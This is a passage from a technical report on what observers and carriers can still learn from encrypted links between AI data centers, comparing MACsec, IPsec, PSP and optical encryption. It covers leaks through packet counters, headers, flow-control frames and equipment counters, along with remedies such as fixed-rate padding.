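The packet number rises by one with every frame and restarts when the key changes. It supplies part of the nonce and lets the receiver reject frames that an attacker has recorded and sent again. An observer can also use it to count frames they did not capture.

Suppose an observer sees packet number 500 million on an 800 Gb/s link, stops recording, and sees number 1.7 billion 40 seconds later. The sender must have sent 1.2 billion frames in between, or 30 million per second. If most of them carried 1,500-byte packets, the link was about 47% full. The observer needs to know the typical frame length, but a short capture at each end of the gap would probably provide it. Storing every bit of an 800 Gb/s signal is expensive, so the packet number makes long-term monitoring much easier.

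FlexOsec's readable frame number measures only time, whereas MACsec's packet number measures use.

An observer can also count the frames in each channel separately, because MACsec keeps a separate count for each one. IEEE 802.1's *802.1AE*, the standard's official history, records that a 2017 amendment let one sender use several channels when a network might reorder frames of different priorities. If an operator gives training traffic its own priority and channel, that channel's packet number counts only training traffic.

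The original MACsec standard has a 32-bit packet number, which allows about 4.29 billion frames per key. After that the sender needs a new key, because repeating a number would repeat a nonce. Each frame also needs 20 bytes of preamble and gap on the line, so on a full 800 Gb/s link with frames of L bytes, a key lasts:

T = 2³² × (L + 20) × 8 bits ÷ 800 Gb/s

| IP packet | Frame with MACsec | Frames per second | Time until the numbers run out |
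|---|---|---|---|
| 46 bytes | 96 bytes | 862 million | 5.0 seconds |
| 1,500 bytes | 1,550 bytes | 63.7 million | 67 seconds |
| 9,000 bytes | 9,050 bytes | 11.0 million | 6.5 minutes |

Changing keys every minute, or every five seconds in the worst case, would be awkward, so IEEE added extended packet numbering in 2013, which lengthens the packet number to 64 bits. Even with the smallest frames, an 800 Gb/s link would take about 680 years to use all the numbers.

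Extended numbering leaves a 32-bit counter readable, because each frame still includes the lower 32 bits of the packet number. The two ends track the upper 32 bits themselves, and Seaman notes that the key-agreement protocol can restore them if the ends lose synchronization after a break of more than two seconds. When the visible counter runs out, it now returns to zero instead of forcing a key change. An observer who samples it every four seconds will never miss a full cycle, but one who waits ten minutes may not know how many cycles have passed. The key-agreement messages may reveal that number too, since they include the upper bits unencrypted.

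### Router addresses and host addresses

What the MAC addresses reveal depends on whether the last device at each site is a router or a switch. Because a router builds a new frame for each hop, every frame between two routed ports has the same pair of addresses, whichever servers are communicating. IEEE 802.1 also notes that the addresses may identify shared devices such as routers and be the same for all the traffic on a link. The first half of a MAC address usually identifies the manufacturer, so an observer may learn who made the routers, but someone who has already found the right fiber would learn little else from the addresses.

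The checkpoint sent from Wisconsin to Atlanta crosses a routed link, so the servers' MAC addresses never reach the interconnect. An operator can instead bridge the two sites, joining them into one Ethernet network whose switches forward frames without rebuilding them. Each frame then keeps the MAC addresses of the sending and receiving servers as it crosses the link, and MACsec leaves both readable. An observer could list the active servers and measure the traffic between each pair. If every server in a cluster sent something across the link, the observer could also estimate the cluster's size by counting the addresses.

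Operators can avoid this exposure and keep the single Ethernet network by putting each server's frame inside an IP packet, using a method such as VXLAN, and sending that packet between two routers. MACsec then encrypts the server's frame, including its addresses, as part of the packet.

### VLAN tags left readable for carriers

MACsec normally encrypts the VLAN tag, but a carrier's switches may need to read one to decide where to send a frame. The 2017 amendment solved this by defining Ethernet Data Encryption devices, which sit between a customer's network and the carrier. The device encrypts the customer's frame, including its original VLAN tag, then adds a second, readable tag in front of the security tag. The carrier can read and change this outer tag without affecting the original.

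A VLAN tag contains a 12-bit network number and a 3-bit priority. If a company puts storage and training traffic on separate VLANs, and the outer tags follow the same division, the carrier can measure the two kinds of traffic separately. It may not know which is which at first, but frame lengths and timing could help it guess.

The 2017 rules made this more likely because they required some encryption devices to copy the customer's own VLAN number into the outer tag. IEEE 802.1's *MAC Privacy protection in Systems* (2020), another draft, relaxed the rule so that several VLANs going to the same place could share one outer number. Members of the group were still recommending this in January 2026, noting that an outer tag can combine several services for better privacy (Rouyer, 2026, minutes of the *January 19-22, 2026 Interim Session*).

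Some products let the operator choose whether to encrypt the VLAN tag. Extreme Networks' *MACsec Operation*, a guide to the company's switches, describes encrypting the frame "excluding the Ethernet header and optionally the 802.1Q header", which is the VLAN tag. If the 802.1Q header is excluded, the customer's original tag stays readable.

An older option, the confidentiality offset, leaves the first 30 or 50 bytes of the data unencrypted. Thirty bytes are enough to expose both IP addresses in an ordinary IPv4 packet, so an operator who uses this option gives up one of MACsec's main advantages. According to Rouyer's minutes, the option's supporters pushed hard for it and then calculated the offsets wrongly. The group deliberately left it out of later cipher suites.

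Readable metadata could also help someone attack a link. The minutes describe an attacker who uses traffic patterns to pick out one customer's frames among many on a carrier's network, then disrupts only those. Encryption keeps the attacker from reading the frames but not from identifying whose they are in this way.

Carriers often move traffic with MPLS, a system of short labels, instead of VLAN tags. Operators already send MACsec-protected Ethernet frames over MPLS. Seaman has proposed a related format for networks that do not carry the original MAC addresses. It would hide those addresses, but the packet number would remain readable because the format reuses the existing security-tag fields.

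### Key-agreement and discovery messages

Some messages never pass through MACsec. Each MACsec port has a controlled side for protected traffic and an uncontrolled side for everything else. The two devices must authenticate each other and agree on keys over the uncontrolled side, because they cannot encrypt anything until they have done so. IEEE 802.1 kept this arrangement in its privacy draft.

MACsec Key Agreement (MKA), the protocol that distributes MACsec's data keys, encrypts each new key inside a message and authenticates the whole message, but leaves the other fields readable. These include the channel identifier, the name of the long-term key and the numbers of recent packets. MKA can also list the cipher suites a device supports. An operator who sets up the long-term key by hand chooses its name, so a name based on a site or customer would be visible to anyone with access to the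 fiber.

MKA keeps running after the link starts because the devices need it to change keys and check that the other end is still there. They normally send a message every two seconds whatever the traffic load, so an observer can't tell from the timing of these messages how heavily the link is used.

Link discovery can reveal more, because a device using the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP) announces its name, port and often its software version to its neighbor. *Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Inter-Datacenter Interconnection* (Cheng and Wang, 2026), a China Mobile presentation, lists LLDP among the control messages that MACsec cannot protect, along with flow-control frames and the spanning-tree messages that switches use to prevent loops.

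MACsec can protect some control messages. Seaman (2024), in *Priority-based Flow Control*, describes spanning-tree frames that a switch protects with MACsec before sending them. Whether MACsec covers a control message depends on whether the protocol uses the protected or unprotected side of the port, and products can differ. Readable control messages are also fairly easy to avoid on an interconnect, since a link between two routers doesn't need spanning-tree messages and an operator can turn LLDP off.

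### Flow control and IEEE 802.1Qdt

Flow-control frames are harder to do without. Many AI clusters use a form of Ethernet designed to lose almost no packets, because recovering a lost one can hold up a whole group of GPUs. When a receiving port starts to run out of memory, it sends its neighbor a priority flow control (PFC) frame to pause some of the incoming traffic. PFC can pause any of eight priorities separately, whereas an older type of pause frame stops everything on the link.

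An unprotected PFC frame is easy to recognize and read. It has a fixed destination address and a fixed EtherType, followed by a list of priorities and a pause time for each. The longest pause is 65,535 units of 512 bits, which at 800 Gb/s is about 42 microseconds, so a port that stays congested has to keep sending PFC frames. An observer can use them to learn when the receiver was overloaded, for how long, and in which traffic class. Frame lengths and idle characters alone would not reveal that, because a quiet period could also mean the sender had nothing to send.

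The existing standard for network bridges is unclear about whether MACsec should protect PFC frames. Its own diagram shows them outside the encryption, according to slides from IEEE (2021). IEEE is working on an amendment, 802.1Qdt, to settle the matter. The project's web page, IEEE 802.1's *P802.1Qdt*, includes MACsec protection of PFC frames in the project's scope and emphasizes large and geographically dispersed data centers.

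The amendment is years from completion. Its latest draft, version 0.4, dates from July 2024, and *Closing Plenary* (Parsons, 2026) still listed that version two years later. In a request for three more years, also titled *P802.1Qdt*, IEEE 802.1 described the draft as 40% stable and expected to submit the finished standard in March 2029. It cited customers who want all frames between data centers encrypted, and called the current rules for using PFC with MACsec "inconsistent and incomplete".

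Seaman's 2024 contribution to the project describes two arrangements. In the first, MACsec protects only data, and PFC frames travel outside it, as they do now. In the second, the port sends PFC frames through MACsec like any other frame, which would stop an attacker from forging one to halt traffic. Encryption would also hide the priorities and pause times in those frames.

Encrypting PFC frames with MACsec would hide which traffic had to stop. An observer could still count the frames and record when they appeared, because MACsec leaves their special destination address readable.

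Cheng and Wang argue that protecting PFC in the MAC layer adds complexity. Rouyer's minutes record a reply that their description was incorrect. The main complication is that the devices need to measure the delay between a pause request and its effect. According to the reply, including MACsec in this measurement is not a significant problem.

PFC may be uncommon on the longest links because it needs a large buffer there. After a receiver sends a pause request, it must store everything that arrives until the request takes effect. Seaman calculates the buffer size as the link speed multiplied by the round-trip time, including processing delays. Counting only the travel time in the fiber, an 800 Gb/s port needs about 60 megabytes for a 60 km link and 1.1 gigabytes for the 1,130 km from Wisconsin to Atlanta. An operator might accept the buffer for the shorter link but prefer another method of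 congestion control for the longer one. A local switch between the AI cluster and the long link can also keep the cluster's PFC frames within the site.

All bridges discard frames sent to PFC's special address, so on a carrier's switched Ethernet service the frames go no farther than the first carrier switch. Given this and the distance limit, the leak seems most relevant to direct links within a metropolitan area.

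### MACsec inside a coherent module

Router makers have usually put MACsec in the main switching chip or in a separate chip nearby. Marvell, which makes chips for optical equipment, reports that MACsec is moving into coherent modules. MACsec in the module does not give the same protection as FlexOsec, even though both encrypt in the last device before the fiber.

The module receives a stream of 66-bit blocks from the router. MACsec works on frames, so the module first has to find the frames in this stream. It then encrypts each frame and turns the encrypted frames back into blocks, with idle characters between the frames. Cheng and Wang describe this as two full sets of Ethernet processing placed back to back, and an earlier set of IEEE slides, *considerations on a new solution of network link security*, shows the same arrangement in a diagram. After this processing, the module packs the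 blocks into FlexO frames or a similar long-distance format.

Someone who taps the fiber can recover the Ethernet blocks from the FlexO payload, because without FlexOsec that payload has no encryption of its own. The blocks reveal the start and end of every frame, the MAC addresses, the packet numbers and the idle characters. Moving MACsec from the router into the module changes the cost and the choice of equipment, but the tapper sees much the same.

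Moving encryption into the module leaves the short connection between the router's chip and the module unencrypted. That connection is inside the customer's equipment, so it matters less than the fiber, but someone with access to the router could read plaintext there. The router may also send flow-control frames to the module in plain form, and whether the module encrypts them depends on its design.

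An operator who wants to hide the load needs a module that encrypts the continuous stream instead of separate frames. FlexOsec is one way to do this. IEEE 802 Nendica's *follow up discussion of ethernet link security for datacenter interconnection* (2025) proposed adding a similar function to long-distance Ethernet itself, in slides presented to a group that explores ideas for new standards. Cheng and Wang took the proposal to the MACsec experts in January 2026 and pointed out that encrypting the stream would cover frame headers and the gaps between frames, and that unused bits in the line format could hold the encryption data.

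The experts were not persuaded that Ethernet needed a new standard for this. Rouyer's minutes record comments that ITU-T had already standardized the mechanism and that nothing prevented its use with the new 800 Gb/s Ethernet interfaces. The objections concerned duplication, key management and the presentation's account of MACsec's costs, not whether encrypting the stream hides more.

### MAC Privacy protection (IEEE 802.1AEdk-2023)

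IEEE has standardized a remedy for most of these leaks. IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEdk* describes an amendment that puts whole user frames, including their MAC addresses, inside larger frames before MACsec encrypts them. The only addresses an observer sees are those of the two privacy devices. *MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2022) explains the two ways of sending these larger frames. A privacy frame can add padding to disguise the length, but it leaves when the user's frame does, so timing remains visible. A privacy channel sends frames of one size at regular intervals, packs or splits the user's frames to fit, and sends pure padding when there is no data. The packet number then rises at a steady rate and no longer reveals the load. Seaman's 2024 text would also allow PFC frames in the channel. An observer could still see the channel's frame size and interval, any change an operator made to them,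 and any traffic the operator left outside the channel.

The protection uses bandwidth for padding and adds delay when it packs frames together, as IEEE 802.1's 2019 proposal, *MAC Privacy protection*, notes. Fedyk (2021), in *MACsec Privacy Rate Specification*, calculated that a 1,518-byte user frame takes up 1,596 bytes on the line, compared with 1,542 bytes without protection. Privacy accounts for only 18 of the 54 extra bytes. Packing many short frames together can save bandwidth. A channel that fills a dedicated link may also have little effect, since the padding uses capacity that would otherwise be idle and the added delay is small compared with the 5.6 milliseconds of travel from Wisconsin to Atlanta. There is little evidence of actual products. Seaman mentions users who already combined MACsec with non-standard extensions, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy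 Linux Kernel Module* describes a project to add the standard to Linux. The laboratory is writing its own test traffic generator because no open-source MAC Privacy data exists. Such software could help others test the format, but an 800 Gb/s router port would need the feature in hardware.

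## What does IPsec hide, and what stays readable?

IPsec can cross routers that MACsec cannot, because each encrypted packet has an IP header that routers can read. When two gateways encrypt the traffic, this header contains the gateways' addresses, and IPsec encrypts the servers' addresses along with the data. An observer can still see the length and timing of every packet, a running count of packets, and often the priority and congestion marks that the gateway copied from the original. IPsec also leaves the Ethernet header and everything that isn't an IP packet unencrypted, so someone tapping the fiber can usually learn more from an IPsec link than from one that uses MACsec or optical encryption.

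### The ESP packet

Two gateways first agree on a security association (SA), a set of keys and settings for traffic in one direction. The sending gateway adds a short trailer to a server's IP packet and encrypts both, usually with AES-GCM. It then adds an IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) header, and a new IP header in front of that. The table shows the resulting tunnel-mode packet as it crosses an Ethernet link.

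| Field | Bytes | Readable or hidden | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Readable | The ports at the two ends of this hop |
| Outer IP header | 20 (40 for IPv6) | Readable | The gateways' addresses, the packet's length, that it uses ESP, and often its priority |
| Security parameters index (SPI) | 4 | Readable | Which SA the packet belongs to |
| Sequence number | 4 | Readable | How many packets the gateway has sent on this SA |
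| Initialization vector | 8 | Readable | Usually nothing more |
| Original IP packet | Same as the original | Hidden | Only its approximate length |
| Traffic-flow padding (optional) | Variable | Hidden | Nothing; it disguises the length |
| Alignment padding | Usually 0–3 | Hidden | Nothing |
| Padding length and next-header code | 2 | Hidden | Nothing |
| Integrity value | 16 | Readable, but looks random | Nothing |
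| Ethernet checksum | 4 | Readable | Nothing more |

With IPv4 and AES-GCM, the outer header and the fixed ESP fields add 54 bytes to the original packet. The gateway also pads the encrypted part to a multiple of four bytes, so a 1,500-byte packet becomes 1,556 bytes. An observer who sees 1,556 bytes can infer that the original packet had between 1,499 and 1,502 bytes, an estimate almost as precise as with MACsec.

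The gateway can disguise packet lengths by adding traffic-flow padding. In tunnel mode the receiver can always remove this padding, because the original IP header contains the packet's true length. The gateway can also send dummy packets, which an observer cannot tell from real ones because the next-header code that marks them is encrypted. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* describes the most secure approach as sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate, which would look much like an encrypted link at layer 1 or 2. It also describes this approach as impractical for many networks, since every SA would need its own share of the site's bandwidth.

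The sequence number starts at 1 for each new SA and rises with every packet, so it reveals the same kind of count as MACsec's packet number. Fast gateways use 64-bit numbers but normally send only the lower 32 bits. On a full 800 Gb/s link with 1,500-byte packets, the visible part wraps around about every 68 seconds. The specification describes a counter that rises by one per packet, but Hopps, in *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, interprets the specification as allowing gaps. Random gaps would make an observer's count less accurate, but an ordinary gateway has no reason to add them.

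ESP can also authenticate packets without encrypting them, and every implementation must support this option. Unlike MACsec, ESP has no readable flag showing whether a packet is encrypted, but an observer can check whether the bytes after the ESP header look like an ordinary IP packet.

The gateways use a protocol called IKEv2 to agree on keys. Its first two messages are unencrypted and list the ciphers the gateways support. IKEv2 encrypts the later messages, including the names by which the gateways identify themselves, so it reveals less than MACsec's key-agreement protocol. An observer can still see when the gateways exchange these messages.

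### Transport mode

Two servers can use ESP without gateways, in transport mode. The sending server keeps the original IP header in front and encrypts only what follows it, which hides the data and port numbers but leaves both servers' addresses readable. On an AI interconnect, an observer could measure the traffic between each pair of servers, as on a bridged link with MACsec.

Gibson and Clouse (2011), in *Intrusion Detection and Ubiquitous Host to Host Encryption*, studied what a network monitor could still learn from IPsec traffic. They identified four useful fields: the source and destination addresses, the packet size, and the time to live, which is the number of router hops a packet can still make. In a 1998 set of test traffic with labeled attacks, they ignored everything IPsec would have hidden and compared the packet sizes in attacks with those in normal traffic.

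Packet size varied less in attack flows than in normal ones, although average size did not help to tell them apart. The standard deviation was 50 bytes or less in more than 95% of the attack flows, compared with 60% of the normal ones. A monitor that relied on this difference would raise many false alarms, because most normal flows also had uniform packets. Gibson and Clouse acknowledge that the test data has serious flaws, and they did not manage to build the detector they wanted. Their result is some evidence that packet lengths can distinguish kinds of traffic without ports or content, but traffic from 1998 is a poor guide to AI training traffic.

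Tunnel mode makes this kind of analysis harder. All the servers' packets share one pair of gateway addresses, so an observer has to separate the conversations before comparing them.

### What the gateway copies into the outer header

A gateway writes most of the outer header from scratch. *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Kent and Seo) specifies which fields it may copy from the original packet. The gateway uses its own addresses and time to live and never copies IP options, but by default it copies two fields that help routers handle congestion.

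One field that stays readable is the Differentiated Services (DS) field, six bits that indicate how routers should prioritize a packet. Gibson and Clouse dismissed it because few networks used it at the time, but an AI operator may well use it to separate training traffic from storage traffic. An observer could then measure the two separately, as with readable VLAN tags. Kent and Seo let products offer a setting that writes the same DS value on every outer header, but routers along the way then cannot give urgent packets priority.

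The other copied field is the two-bit Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) field. A congested switch sets these bits to signal that senders should slow down, and many AI clusters use the signals to avoid losing packets. If a switch inside the Wisconsin site marks a packet before it reaches the gateway, the gateway copies the mark into the outer header. Someone tapping the fiber outside the site can therefore learn about congestion inside it.

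Copying these fields also creates a covert channel. Malicious software on a server could set the bits to send information past the encryption to an accomplice on the fiber. *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, records that IPsec's designers considered two bits per packet a manageable risk. But the channel's capacity grows with link speed. A full 800 Gb/s link with 9,000-byte packets sends about 11 million packets per second, so two bits in each would come to 22 Mb/s, though one compromised server could use only its own share of that.

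The integrity value does not cover the outer IP header, because routers have to change parts of it. A carrier could add false congestion marks there, and the packet would still pass the integrity check. Under Kent and Seo's rules, the receiving gateway copies a congestion mark into the original packet if that packet supports ECN, so false marks could make the servers send data more slowly. The gateway ignores changes to the DS field by default.

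### Parallel security associations

A single security association (SA) mixes all the traffic between two gateways, which is good for privacy but slow to process in software. Each packet needs the next sequence number, so processors that share an SA must wait for one another. In *Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2) Support for Per-Resource Child Security*, Antony, Brunner and colleagues specify how to set up several SAs for the same traffic, usually one per processor, each with its own key and sequence number. They report that this raised throughput from 5 Gb/s on one processor to 40–60 Gb/s on 25 to 30 processors.

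An observer can tell these SAs apart by their SPIs. How much that reveals depends on how the gateway divides the traffic. If it sends packets to each processor in turn, every SA carries a similar mixture. But gateways often keep each connection on one processor so that its packets stay in order, which gives them all the same SPI. If one connection carries a large checkpoint while the rest carry short messages, an observer will see one SA's sequence number rise much faster than the others.

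Parallel SAs also make it easier to count a link's packets with only occasional checks. If 30 SAs evenly share a full 800 Gb/s link, each visible sequence number wraps around after about 34 minutes, instead of 68 seconds with a single SA. An observer could check every half hour and still count every packet, unless the gateways changed keys between checks.

Some operators create a separate SA for each priority. Routers may deliver urgent packets ahead of earlier ones, and if all of them shared an SA, the receiver might reject the late ones as replays by an attacker. Separate SAs prevent this, but an observer can use the SPIs to sort packets by priority even if every outer header has the same DS value. IPsec can also create an SA for each connection, using a feature called "populate from packet", though Antony and colleagues note that few products support it.

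Load balancing can cause a similar leak. Two data centers usually have several links between them, and routers choose one for each packet using its addresses and port numbers. An ESP packet has no readable ports, so all the traffic between two gateways may use the same link. Operators can use several gateway addresses or wrap each ESP packet in a UDP header with a varying source port. Routers can then spread the traffic across the links, but an observer can use the same addresses or ports to separate it.

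### What crosses the link outside the tunnel

IPsec protects only IP packets, and only those its policy selects. Each gateway has an ordered list of rules that determine whether it protects a packet, discards it or lets it bypass IPsec. A packet that bypasses IPsec leaves in its original form, so an overly broad bypass rule can expose ordinary traffic.

Other messages never reach the rules at all. The table shows what may stay readable on a link that uses only IPsec.

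| Traffic | Why IPsec does not encrypt it | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet headers and idle characters | The port adds them after IPsec | The port addresses and how busy the link is |
| Address resolution (ARP) | It does not use IP packets | Which IP address belongs to which port |
| Link discovery and flow control | They do not use IP packets | Device names, software versions and some congestion |
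| Routing messages between border routers | The routers may be outside the tunnel, or the protocol may not use IP | The networks that each router can reach |
| Monitoring of the border routers | The messages may not pass through a gateway | Anything that the monitoring software does not encrypt |

Address resolution reveals little on a direct link between two routers, because it shows only the addresses of those two ports. Routing messages can reveal much more. If the gateways are behind the border routers, the border routers need to exchange only routes to the gateways, but an operator may configure them to announce the internal networks as well. An observer could then read the address ranges that tunnel mode was supposed to hide.

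An operator can hide internal routing messages by sending them through the IPsec tunnel. IS-IS, a routing protocol common in large networks, runs directly over Ethernet, so routers first have to wrap its messages in IP packets before IPsec can encrypt them.

Adding MACsec underneath would encrypt the routing and address-resolution messages and the outer IP header, but not hide frame lengths or idle characters.

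### Routers that never hold the plaintext

The readable outer header also gives IPsec its main advantage, which is that routers can forward a packet without decrypting any of it. Suppose the route from Wisconsin to Atlanta passes through a carrier's IP routers in Chicago and Nashville. If the companies protected each link with MACsec instead, both routers would have to decrypt every frame to find the IP address, then encrypt the packet again for the next link. Anyone who controlled one of the routers could copy the plaintext.

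When one carrier hands IPsec traffic to another, neither needs a key, and the customer doesn't have to trust either of them with the content. A compromised router could still record packet counts, lengths and times. It could also drop or delay packets, but the receiving gateway would reject any packet whose encrypted part had been changed.

If a gateway encrypts the traffic, packets travel in plaintext between the server and the gateway. The server could close this gap by encrypting the packets itself in transport mode, but its own IP address would then be readable on the interconnect.

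An operator can combine ESP's two modes. The server encrypts the data in transport mode, and the gateway encrypts the result in tunnel mode. The gateway never holds the plaintext, and an observer on the interconnect sees only the gateways' addresses. The disadvantages are an extra round of encryption and two sets of keys.

### Enhanced ESP and PSP

Two newer formats try to make IPsec-style encryption work better at data-center speeds. Both can leave more readable than ESP in tunnel mode.

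| Information | ESP in tunnel mode | Enhanced ESP in tunnel mode | PSP on TCP traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server addresses | Hidden | Hidden unless the operator exposes inner headers | Readable |
| Packet counter | Lower 32 bits | All 64 bits, or omitted | No separate sequence number |
| Labels that can separate flows | SPI | SPI and session ID | SPI, with up to one per connection |
| Code for the type of data inside | Hidden | Hidden unless the operator exposes inner headers | Readable |
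| Port numbers inside | Hidden | Hidden unless the operator exposes inner headers | Hidden unless the operator exposes part of the TCP header |

Enhanced ESP (EESP) is a possible successor to ESP. The latest version is an IETF working-group draft from August, *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026). EESP has no assigned IP protocol number yet, and the only implementation the draft lists is early-stage code for Linux.

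Enhanced ESP adds a readable 16-bit session ID, which can divide one SA into up to 65,536 parts. A gateway can assign these parts to different processors, paths or priorities, and give each its own key and sequence number. This would be easier to manage than many parallel SAs, but an observer could separate the traffic in much the same way as with parallel SAs.

Each packet also contains the full 64-bit sequence number. An observer who saw two packets sent a week apart could calculate how many were sent in between, if the gateways had not changed keys. The two ends can agree to omit the number when other software already rejects repeated packets. This would hide the count only if the initialization vector was not also a counter.

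The largest potential leak is the crypt offset, an option that leaves the start of the original packet unencrypted so that network equipment can read it. In one example, Klassert and colleagues leave 32 bytes readable, including the whole inner IPv4 and UDP headers, so an observer could see the servers' addresses and port numbers even in tunnel mode. Klassert and colleagues expect operators to use this option mainly within a single data center, but an operator could turn it on for internal monitoring and forget to turn it off for traffic between sites.

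Google designed PSP to encrypt very large numbers of connections in network hardware. Google's *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* explains that each connection can have its own key. According to the Linux kernel's *PSP Security Protocol* documentation, the receiver does not need to store all these keys because it can derive them from a device key and information in the packet.

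PSP wraps the encrypted data in a UDP packet. The Linux kernel source file */linux/include/net/psp/types.h* defines a 16-byte header with an SPI, an initialization vector, a crypt offset and a code for the type of data inside. One bit of the SPI shows which of two device keys is in use, so an observer may notice when the operator changes keys. If every connection has its own SPI, an observer can also count the connections and measure the traffic on each.

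PSP has a crypt offset for the same reason as Enhanced ESP. Google Cloud describes leaving part of the TCP header readable as a critical feature, because it lets the company identify which application sent each packet. It says IPsec cannot do this, although Enhanced ESP could. Anyone else on the path can read the same bytes, so an operator that sends PSP traffic between sites has a good reason to encrypt the underlying link too.

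### Fixed-size packets at a constant rate (RFC 9347)

Hopps specifies the best remedy for IPsec's traffic-pattern leaks in RFC 9347. As in a MAC Privacy channel, the gateway repacks and pads the traffic into packets of one size and sends them at a constant rate. To fill the 400 Gb/s link in the earlier example, it would send about 5.5 million 9,000-byte packets per second at both noon and one o'clock, so neither the lengths nor the sequence numbers would reveal the load. By default, the gateway doesn't copy the DS or ECN fields. An observer could still see the gateways' addresses, the chosen rate and any traffic outside the tunnel. Hopps permits a constant rate only where the operator controls the whole path, because the gateway doesn't slow down for congestion. A second mode does slow down, but it hides the load only if the customer's own traffic isn't causing the congestion.

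Hopps calculates that 9,000-byte packets would leave 98.9% of a 10 Gb/s Ethernet link for the original traffic, and 1,500-byte packets 93.8%. If a gateway instead padded each 40-byte packet to 1,500 bytes, only 2.6% would remain. The added delay would be about 7 microseconds at most, and less on faster links. The documentation page *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)* for strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program, reports that Linux 6.14 and strongSwan 6.0.2 can combine and split packets, but that the Linux kernel does not yet pad small packets or send at a constant rate. Hopps's calculations therefore cannot yet be tested on Linux, and an operator who turns on the "iptfs" setting may get better efficiency without hiding the load. If the other gateway does not support the new mode, strongSwan automatically returns to ordinary tunnel mode, so the operator also needs to check which mode is in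 use.

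## Who sees what on dark fiber and on a leased wavelength?

On dark fiber, a customer can use all three methods. With optical encryption, someone who taps the fiber can see little more than the number of wavelengths and some overhead fields. On a leased wavelength, the carrier usually receives the traffic as Ethernet, so the customer's own encryption has to be MACsec or IPsec. The carrier can't read the encrypted content, but it can measure the size and timing of every frame.

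### The three methods compared

The table shows what someone who tapped the fiber between two sites and recovered the bits could learn if the customer used only one encryption method.

| Information | Optical encryption | MACsec | IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site identity | Depends: visible if the operator puts site names in readable identifiers or management messages | Depends: visible if key names or discovery messages include site names | Depends: visible if the gateways use public addresses, which anyone can look up |
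| Host addresses | Hidden | Depends: hidden on a link between routers; MAC addresses visible if the operator bridges the sites | Depends: hidden in tunnel mode; visible in transport mode |
| Protocol | Hidden, except that a code shows whether the payload is Ethernet or OTN | Depends: hidden in encrypted frames; visible in control messages outside MACsec | Depends: hidden in tunnel mode; visible in traffic outside the tunnel |
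| Frame size | Hidden | Visible, unless the customer adds MAC Privacy protection | Visible to within a few bytes, unless the gateway pads packets |
| Frame timing | Hidden | Visible, unless the customer uses a privacy channel | Visible, unless the gateway sends at a constant rate |
| Average load | Depends: hidden if the circuit has a fixed size and no readable management message reports traffic | Visible, unless the customer uses a privacy channel | Visible, unless the gateway sends at a constant rate |
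| Installed capacity | Visible from the number and width of the wavelengths | Visible in the same way | Visible in the same way |

Optical encryption differs most from the other two methods in frame size, timing and load.

Site identity matters most to a tapper who has not yet found the right fiber. A cable with 144 strands may serve dozens of companies, and recording every strand would be very expensive. A site name in an identifier, or a gateway address registered to a cloud company, could show the tapper which strand to record.

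### Dark fiber

On dark fiber, the customer runs the transponders and so holds the optical keys. The main observer is then someone tapping the fiber, who might be an outsider or work for the fiber's owner.

Private fiber does not by itself prevent tapping. Lightwave's *Security Strategies for Data Center Interconnect* (2017) cites the revelation that Google's and Yahoo's private backbones had been tapped. A marketing manager at Infinera wrote it, and Infinera, an equipment maker, sold encryption products and so had a reason to stress the risk.

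### A wavelength with an Ethernet handoff

Tinka (2024) estimated in *Re: MACSEC*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that most new leased circuits that year carried Ethernet over wavelengths.

On a leased wavelength, the customer's optical layer ends at the carrier's transponder, which turns the router's signal back into bits. If the customer uses MACsec, the carrier receives encrypted frames but can still read the addresses, packet numbers and idle characters.

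A transponder can carry frames without examining them, but many transponders count them to help find faults. Cisco lists Ethernet traffic statistics for the customer-facing ports of its NCS 1004 OTN-Xponder transponder card. Some transport equipment also counts frames by size. Tejas Networks' *Viewing Ethernet Performance Statistics* describes separate counters for packets of 64 bytes, 65 to 127 bytes and so on.

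If a customer uses MACsec to encrypt 1,500-byte packets that half fill a 400 Gb/s link, the carrier's counters would record about 14.3 billion frames and 22.2 terabytes in 15 minutes. Dividing the bytes by the frames gives 1,550, and subtracting MACsec's fixed overhead gives the original packet size. Real traffic has a mixture of sizes, so the average would be less informative, but the size counters would show much of that mixture. These counters are routine maintenance data, so the carrier could learn all this without capturing any frames.

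If the carrier turns on optical encryption between its own transponders, someone tapping the long-distance fiber can no longer read the frames. The carrier still can, because its equipment handles them before encryption at one end and after decryption at the other. A customer who adds no encryption of their own is therefore trusting the carrier with the content as well as the metadata.

### Carrier-held and customer-held keys

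Several carriers let customers control the keys for optical encryption. Colt's *Encryption for Wave Services* offers customers exclusive access to key management and the encryption settings. Each customer gets dedicated hardware, which can sit in the customer's own rack. Deutsche Telekom's *High-performance Layer 1 encryption service with ultra-low latency and scalable bandwidth* describes a similar arrangement, with equipment at the customer's site and security settings that only the customer manages. Lumen also puts its equipment on the customer's premises, but customers manage the keys through Lumen's online portal.

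The location of the encrypting transponder matters as much as the keys. If it is in the carrier's building, the cable leading to it carries whatever the customer's router sends, and someone in that building could tap the cable. If it is in the customer's locked rack, the customer controls that cable, and the carrier's other equipment along the route handles only the encrypted signal.

Customer-held keys don't necessarily hide the traffic load from the carrier. The transponder receives unencrypted Ethernet on its customer-facing port, and if the carrier maintains the transponder remotely, it may be able to read that port's frame counters. The customer also has to trust the carrier's software to keep the keys private, particularly if the customer manages them through the carrier's portal. A customer could ask for a contract that bars the carrier from reading the counters, or add MACsec so that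 the transponder never receives plaintext.

Mplify's *Product Attributes and Use Cases for Quantum-Safe Services* (2026), a standard from an industry body that defines carrier services, names two ways of managing keys. In "network integrated key agreement", the network controls how the two ends agree on keys. In "overlay key agreement", a separate system establishes the keys and delivers them to the encryption equipment. Overlay key agreement could keep keys away from the carrier, but only if someone else runs the separate system. A carrier that sells overlay key agreement could also run that system itself.

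These services may also be too slow for large AI links. Colt and Lumen advertise encryption at up to 100 Gb/s, and Deutsche Telekom up to 200 Gb/s, while current long-distance modules run at 800 Gb/s.

### OTN handoffs and leased spectrum

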